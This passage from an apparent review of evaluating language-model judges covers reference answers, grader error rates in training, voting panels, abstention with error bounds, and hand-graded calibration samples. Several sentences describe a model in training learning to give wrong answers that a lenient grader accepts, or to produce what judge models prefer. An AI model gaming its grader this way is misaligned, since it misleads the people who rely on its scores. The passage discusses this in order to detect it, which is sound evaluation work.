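These figures are for the average of the five models' marks. None of the correlations differs reliably from zero, so the guidance did not help the models rank the scripts in the same order as the human markers.

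The human markers hardly agreed with one another either. The average correlation between two markers was 0.054, so their combined mark is a poor measure of quality. A rough calculation from their agreement suggests that even a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only about 0.4 with that mark. The models fell well short of that, but the study can't show whether guidance would help on essays that people can rank consistently.

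The scored examples cut the average error by three-quarters but didn't improve how the models ranked the scripts. The models had learned the usual range of marks and gave most scripts something near the human average of 66. Judging by the spread of the human marks, giving every script that average would leave an error of only two or three marks, so the models' error of 3.2 is no evidence that they could recognize a good essay.

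### Adapting the reference to the response

A fixed reference can penalize good answers that differ from it, and one response is to write a new reference for each answer. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve the answer being graded, then gave the judge the revised version as the reference. A good answer needs little revision, so it stays closer to its reference than a poor one does.

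In their example, the task is to finish a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human reference, the child chokes at a party. The candidate has him drop apples he brought from class, which is a different ending but not necessarily worse. The revised version keeps the dropped apples and improves the writing, so the judge can compare how well the two texts tell the same story.

Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the judge's scores followed human ratings. The table gives the results for GPT-4 as both reviser and judge.

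| Task | No reference | Human reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summarization | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Describing data in words | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story generation | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

The human reference helped most in translation, where the source text limits what a good answer can contain. It did harm in story generation, where almost nothing limits the answer. For a smaller judge, a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on stories was 0.257 without a reference, 0.088 with the human reference and 0.260 with the adapted one. The adapted reference was therefore barely better than none on stories, and its main benefit was avoiding the harm done by the fixed human reference.

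This supports the October study's account of why references fail, although the two differ on summaries. The human reference slightly improved GPT-4's correlation on summaries, while the reference summary in the October study made Gemini 2.5 Flash mark far more correct sentences as wrong when it also had the article. Both results can be right, because a judge that is too harsh on every summary can still rank them well. Rank correlation ignores that harshness, but balanced accuracy counts every correct sentence marked wrong.

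The method in *RevisEval* is risky to use for mathematics. The reviser sees the candidate answer before it writes the reference, just as a judge solving the problem in the grading prompt sees the answer first. If the reviser keeps the candidate's mistake, the judge will compare the wrong answer with a polished copy that contains the same error.

### Reference-guided training on open-ended tasks

The strongest evidence for using references on open-ended tasks comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The paper tested 11 open models on five sets of answer pairs and measured how often they chose the answer people preferred. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. With the best reference-guided prompt, the models agreed with people 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% for the paper's own prompt without a reference. On instruction-controlled summarization,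 agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

With an older, less explicit prompt, the judges reached only 74.0% with the same references. On MT-bench, they did about as well with the best prompt that included a reference (76.7%) as with the best prompt that didn't (76.5%).

These results don't contradict the October study, because choosing between two answers is a different task from finding errors in one. If neither summary covers the same facts as the reference, the judge can penalize both and still choose the better one. The prompt includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This can fit people's preference for concise answers, but a similar instruction would worsen the problem with news summaries.

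The paper then used the judges for training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then used a reference to compare pairs of its own answers, and a second round of training made it more likely to produce the preferred ones. No human or outside model supplied further preferences.

Using references during judging raised the final models' scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended instruction following, compared with the same procedure without references. The whole second round added about 20 and 17 points, so most of its benefit came from self-judging, which worked even without a reference. Both tests also rely on language-model judges, so the trained models may have become better at the tasks, or partly at producing what such judges prefer.

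### Scores attached to a reference

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied prompts that show the judge a reference answer together with its score. Five judges rated 2,001 responses from 1 to 5, and the reference's score was on the same scale. A reference with a score of 2 can be an accurate example of what deserves a 2, and it shouldn't affect the score of a better response.

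Three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B) tended to give scores close to the reference's own score when that score was between 1 and 4. A reference improved the two Qwen judges' agreement with human scores only when it had a score of 4 or 5. Across the judges, agreement generally rose with the reference's score, and Li and colleagues recommend using only references that deserve full marks.

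The shift may have come from the quality of the references rather than the scores attached to them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the lower-scoring references to fit the description of each score, so a reference with a 2 was also a worse text. Showing the judges the same text with different scores would separate the two explanations.

Other experiments suggest that the number could plausibly affect the grade. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a random earlier score lowered most judges' grades, and in the physics study, scored example essays moved the marks towards the human average. A full-mark reference avoids part of the difficulty because a judge can use it as the standard for the top score, but the judge still has to decide how much to deduct for each shortcoming.

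### Control submissions

An evaluator can look for these failures by giving the judge answers whose correct grade is known. Zubaer and colleagues did this for their law benchmark, in which three open models grade each opinion and the median grade is its score out of 100. The reference solutions scored 100 when submitted as candidates' answers, while solutions to the wrong case and submissions that only repeated the facts of the case scored 0.

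Each control tests for a different failure. A reference solution that scored below 100 would show that the judges can't recognize an ideal answer. A solution to another case has the length, structure and vocabulary of an excellent opinion, so a high score would mean that the judges reward legal style. An answer that only repeats the facts has the right names and events but no analysis, so a high score would mean that the judges are merely matching the topic.

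The judges passed all three controls, but these are easier to grade than real submissions. The 32 models that Zubaer and colleagues tested scored between 4.81 and 76.42, and a judge can grade the extremes correctly but still rank the opinions in between badly. People also find this middle range hard to grade. A regrading study that Zubaer and colleagues cite found that the harshest and most generous marks for the same law answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

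The controls also leave most of the causes described above untested. Grading a submission identical to the reference doesn't test whether the judges would accept a different but equally sound solution. That would require a second expert solution that uses a different method. Testing whether the judges catch hidden errors would require a reference solution with one broken step and the conclusion left intact. For numerical questions, rewriting the correct answer in other units or with other rounding would test how well the judges recognize equivalent forms. Such controls take some expert time, but a few dozen might be enough to reveal a serious weakness.

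### Does test accuracy predict reliability in training?

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers partly predicts how well its verdicts will work as training rewards. In *VerifyBench*, judges with higher scores improved the trained model more. But accuracy combines two kinds of error that have different effects in training.

The three mathematics graders from Gupta and Joshi's survey illustrate this: a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers, a lenient language-model judge, and a strict specialized reward model. The table shows how their error rates would affect training and the results of a test where 80% of answers are correct.

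| Grader | Test accuracy (%) | Average reward for correct minus wrong answers | Chance of rewarding at least one of 16 wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 91.7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 80.3 | 0.50 | over 99 |
| Specialized reward model | 68.2 | 0.59 | 28 |

The language-model judge scores 12 points higher than the reward model on the test, but the reward model separates correct from wrong answers better, so its reward is more useful. The last column covers a problem that the model in training can't solve. If all 16 of its attempts are wrong, any reward goes to a wrong answer. The language-model judge would almost certainly reward at least one of them, and the model would have no correct answer to learn from.

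The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent, but a grader that accepts a particular mistake once will probably accept it again. It may then reject every wrong answer on many problems but consistently reward the same mistake on others, which trains the model more strongly toward that mistake than independent errors would.

Rules look best here partly because competition problems have short answers. *StudyBench* estimates that rules missed most of the correct answers to its textbook problems. Using rules to grade a model's answers to such problems during training may teach it to prefer whichever format the rules can parse.

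A fixed test also measures a grader's error rates only on answers that existed before training. Training makes accepted answers more common, including wrong ones, so the grader's false positive rate can rise even though the grader hasn't changed. A high score on the original test wouldn't reveal this. A language-model judge is probably more exposed to the problem than a rule that compares final answers, because its verdict can depend on anything in the text.

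*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* observed something similar without training. Models revised their own answers using a judge's criticism, and a program checked whether the results met a list of requirements, such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After one revision guided by a judge that couldn't see the requirements, this fell to 70%, and more rounds lowered it further. Models told only to revise reached 87%, and those given an exact list of their failures reached 90%.

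That judge lacked the information it needed, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens with a correct reference. It does suggest that when a system acts on a judge's complaints, false ones can do more harm than missed errors. On the news summaries, giving the judge the reference along with the article helped it find more of the faulty sentences, but also led it to flag many more correct ones. A system that rewrote its summaries based on those flags would often change sentences that were already correct.

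To know whether a grader is still reliable, an evaluator has to recheck it on answers from the model in training. People can periodically grade a new sample of the answers it accepted, using the verified references and reading the reasoning as well as the result. If rewards keep rising while the share of accepted answers that are correct falls, the model is learning to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

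## What can be done when no verified answer exists?

An evaluator without verified answers can have a person check model-written solutions, take a vote among several solvers, let the judge leave uncertain cases ungraded, or test the judge on a sample with known answers. The evaluator can combine these approaches, which differ mainly in how much human work they need and the assumptions they require about the judge's mistakes.

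| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks model-written references | The model solves most questions, and the checker notices when it hasn't | Checking time for every question, plus writing time where the draft is wrong |
| Several solvers vote | Solvers seldom make the same mistake | One solution per solver for each question |
| The judge abstains when unsure | The judge is less confident when it is wrong | Human grading of the remaining cases, plus labelled answers to set the cutoff |
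| The evaluator tests the judge on known questions | The other questions and answers resemble the sample | Perhaps a few hundred hand-graded answers |

### Checking a model's draft

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did nearly as well with checked GPT-4o references as with human-written ones. The checked references also helped weaker judges on questions those judges had got wrong, raising kappa from 0.22 without a reference to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for human-written references.

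But the test covered only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, about 139 of the 200. The other 61 had no correct draft to approve, so a person would have had to write or repair the solution. GPT-4o also most needed a reference when judging those questions. If an evaluator's best model both writes the drafts and grades the answers, checking drafts saves work mainly on the questions where the judge least needs a reference.

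Whether checking saves time depends on how many drafts are right. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write a solution and 20 minutes to check one. Writing all 200 solutions takes 200 hours. Checking 200 drafts takes about 67 hours, and writing solutions to the 61 questions the model didn't solve takes another 61, or about 128 hours in total. If the model had solved only 60 questions, the total would be about 207 hours, slightly more than writing every solution from scratch.

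Checking was also easier in this experiment than it would normally be, because the graders who approved GPT-4o's answers had the human-written solutions in front of them. A checker without a reference solution has to follow the argument line by line and can miss a mistake in a fluent argument, as the undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study did with competition problems. Solving the problem before reading the draft would probably help, but it would take up much of the time the draft saves.

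Collecting draft answers from several models can make it more likely that at least one is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of that gain is luck, because the questions are multiple-choice and 15 models will often include the right option by chance. A person who can recognize the right answer could still pick it from the drafts, but a vote among the same 15 models was right on only 84.3%.

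### Taking a vote

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues tested whether a judge is more useful as a grader or as another solver. Two models answered each mathematics problem. The judge then either chose between their answers or solved the problem itself, with the final answer decided by majority vote among the three. The judge's choices were never more accurate on average than the vote. Even the best judge's choices were on average only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the answers of the stronger of the two models alone.

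These judges are old, but the comparison also shows a problem with using such a vote for grading. If the two candidates agree, their answer wins whatever the judge answers, so two models with the same wrong answer would both pass. An evaluator should instead hold the vote among separate solvers and use their majority answer as the reference.

How much this helps depends on whether the solvers make the same mistakes. Suppose three solvers are each right on 70% of problems. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. At least two are therefore right 78.4% of the time. The outcome in the other 21.6% of cases depends on whether wrong answers can match.

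| | Independent errors, wrong answers never match | Independent errors, only two possible answers | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 78.4% | 70% |
| Majority is wrong | 0% | 21.6% | 30% |
| No majority | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the first column, which is the best case, the vote never produces a wrong reference, and the evaluator can identify the problems that need a person because they have no majority. When errors are fully shared, the three solvers always give the same answer, so the vote is no better than a single solver and the evaluator can't use disagreement to find the mistakes.

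Recent tests of judges voting on verdicts or labels come closer to the last column. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels of its five best judges on correctness grading. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and used three times as many model calls. When judges debated, the group never beat its strongest member.

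Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the effective number of votes is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. With a correlation of 0.391, they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 for ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 votes.

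Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. The result was similar on pairs of model answers, where the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

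Comparing the panel with its best member is somewhat unfair, because an evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel. Voting therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, even if it can't match the best one.

Voting should work better in free-form mathematics, where Liu's four models rarely all gave the same wrong answer. But none of these studies tested a judge with a voted solution as its reference, so the effect on grading is uncertain.

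Taking the majority answer from many attempts by one model requires fewer resources than using several models, but it can lower accuracy on hard problems. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 64 attempts is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a model during training for agreeing with a wrong majority makes it give that answer more often, which enlarges the majority.

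### Letting the judge abstain

The judge doesn't have to grade every answer. A simple rule is to have it solve the problem five times and grade only if at least four solutions agree, passing the other cases to a person. But this rule provides no estimate of how accurate the judge's verdicts will be.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a method that sets an upper limit on the error rate. It measures confidence by the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false" when it gives its verdict, rather than by repeated solutions. A judge that assigns 99% to "true" is much more confident than one that assigns 55%.

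The evaluator first runs the judge on a calibration set of answers with known labels. For each confidence cutoff, the evaluator counts how many verdicts would be accepted and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a sample. For example, if a cutoff accepts 400 verdicts and 28 are wrong, the observed error rate is 7%, but the 95% upper bound is about 9.5%. That cutoff would be acceptable for a target of 10%.

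The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the target. If the judge's confidence in a verdict is below the first cutoff, it searches the web and grades the answer again using the top three results. If its confidence in the new verdict is below a second cutoff, it abstains.

The method's coverage is the share of answers it grades. The table shows coverage for the judge Qwen3-14B on four sets of factual questions, at target error rates of 10% and 20%.

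| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, 10% target | Qwen3-8B's answers, 20% target | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, 10% target | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 5% | 81% | 5% | 51% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 4% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% | 7% | 53% |

Much of this coverage came from web search. On NQ-Open, with a 20% target, the judge could grade 81% of Qwen3-8B's answers when it could search, but only 14% when it couldn't. A search is much less likely to help with a new mathematics problem, whose solution may not be online.

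The measured error rates stayed at or below the targets. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers to TriviaQA with a 10% target, it graded 63% of them and was right on 92% of those. With a 20% target, it graded all of them and was right on 84%. Abstaining on about a third of the answers halved the error rate. On HotpotQA with the 10% target, 95% of its verdicts were right, but it graded only 4% of the answers.

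Badshah and colleagues prove the guarantee for cutoffs fixed in advance, but their main results search many pairs of cutoffs and pick the one with the best coverage. They offer a stricter version that corrects for this search. Their "known" labels came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference, so any mistakes it made affect the measured error rates. The guarantee also requires the calibration answers to come from the same source as the answers to be graded, so a cutoff set on Qwen3-8B's answers gives no guarantee for Llama's.

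An uncertain judge can also pass the case to a stronger model. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, started with the small model Mistral-7B and moved to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when confidence was too low. Each judge simulated several human annotators and used the agreement among them as its confidence. On pairs of chatbot answers, the system met its target of 80% agreement with people while judging 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models decided 88.1% of those. The guarantee covers agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't establish that the chosen answer is correct.

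A judge can meet some error targets only by abstaining often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes this point about extracting data from documents, but the same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of answers and the target is a 10% error rate among the verdicts it keeps. Out of every 100 verdicts, it can keep at most 70 correct ones and about 8 wrong ones, so it must abstain on at least 22 answers even if its confidence perfectly separates right from wrong verdicts.

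### Consistent mistakes

Abstention fails when the judge confidently repeats the same mistake. Suppose a judge solves 100 problems five times each. It gets the right answer every time on 60, the same wrong answer every time on 15, and mixed answers on 25. If it grades only the problems where all five answers agree, it still uses a wrong solution on 15 of those 75, or 20%.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a judge that graded the same proof 16 times and gave it the full 7 marks every time, while the human grade was 5. In one attempt, the judge identified the error in the proof but labeled it a minor typographical mistake. Because all 16 grades were the same, a rule that sends a proof to a person when the judge's grades differ would not have flagged this one.

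A stronger model may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed as common or became more common. All four types of error detector it tested had trouble with consistent errors. Adding information from a second model's internal states improved detection, because different models often make different consistent errors. On hard science problems, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's word-by-word uncertainty could identify the questions on which voting was safe.

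Calibration on labelled answers at least prevents false assurance. In the invented example, it would show that 20% of the judge's most confident solutions are wrong, so the method could not meet a target of 10%. The evaluator would know that the judge isn't reliable enough, but would still have no grades for those answers.

### Testing the judge on known questions

A hand-graded sample can reveal consistent mistakes because it compares the judge with human grades, not with itself or another model. The sample should test how well the judge grades as well as how well it solves, as Kranti and Vajjala do when they compare verdicts with and without a reference.

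The sample has to contain enough wrong answers. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 answers by hand, finds 20 wrong ones, and the judge rejects all 20. The judge's false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound). To lower that bound to 5%, the judge would have to reject all of 59 wrong answers. An evaluator can reach that number more easily by collecting extra wrong answers, as long as they come from the models the judge will grade.

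Small samples also make it hard to choose between similar judges. Kohli's two best judges differed by 1.7 points in accuracy, but with 100 items, the margin of error on each judge's accuracy would be about 9 points. A sample of that size can be enough to rule out a bad judge, but it is usually too small to identify the best one.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors, then choosing a voting rule before grading new answers. Shared errors matter even when the goal is only to compare two systems. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better when they treated the judges as independent, but not when they accounted for shared errors.

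Comparing judges only with one another is cheaper but gives weaker evidence of their accuracy. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this with five judges for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. Their checks uncovered responses that had been cut off and a judge that reported false statements no other judge found. Two locally run judges also scored much like the commercial ones. But DeShong and colleagues point out that judges with the same bias can agree and still be wrong. Only independent expert grading could show whether the judges are accurate, and the team hasn't yet carried out that stage.

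Even a good sample can't replace most of the human grading when the judge is weak. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of hand-graded answers needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 hand-graded answers to measure a model's score precisely enough would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

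The hardest assumption to check is that the judge grades the remaining questions as accurately as the sample. Known answers are easiest to find for older or simpler questions, some of which the judge may have seen in training, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can grade new research problems. It is safer to draw a random sample from the questions that need grading and have experts solve it, even if the sample has to be smaller.
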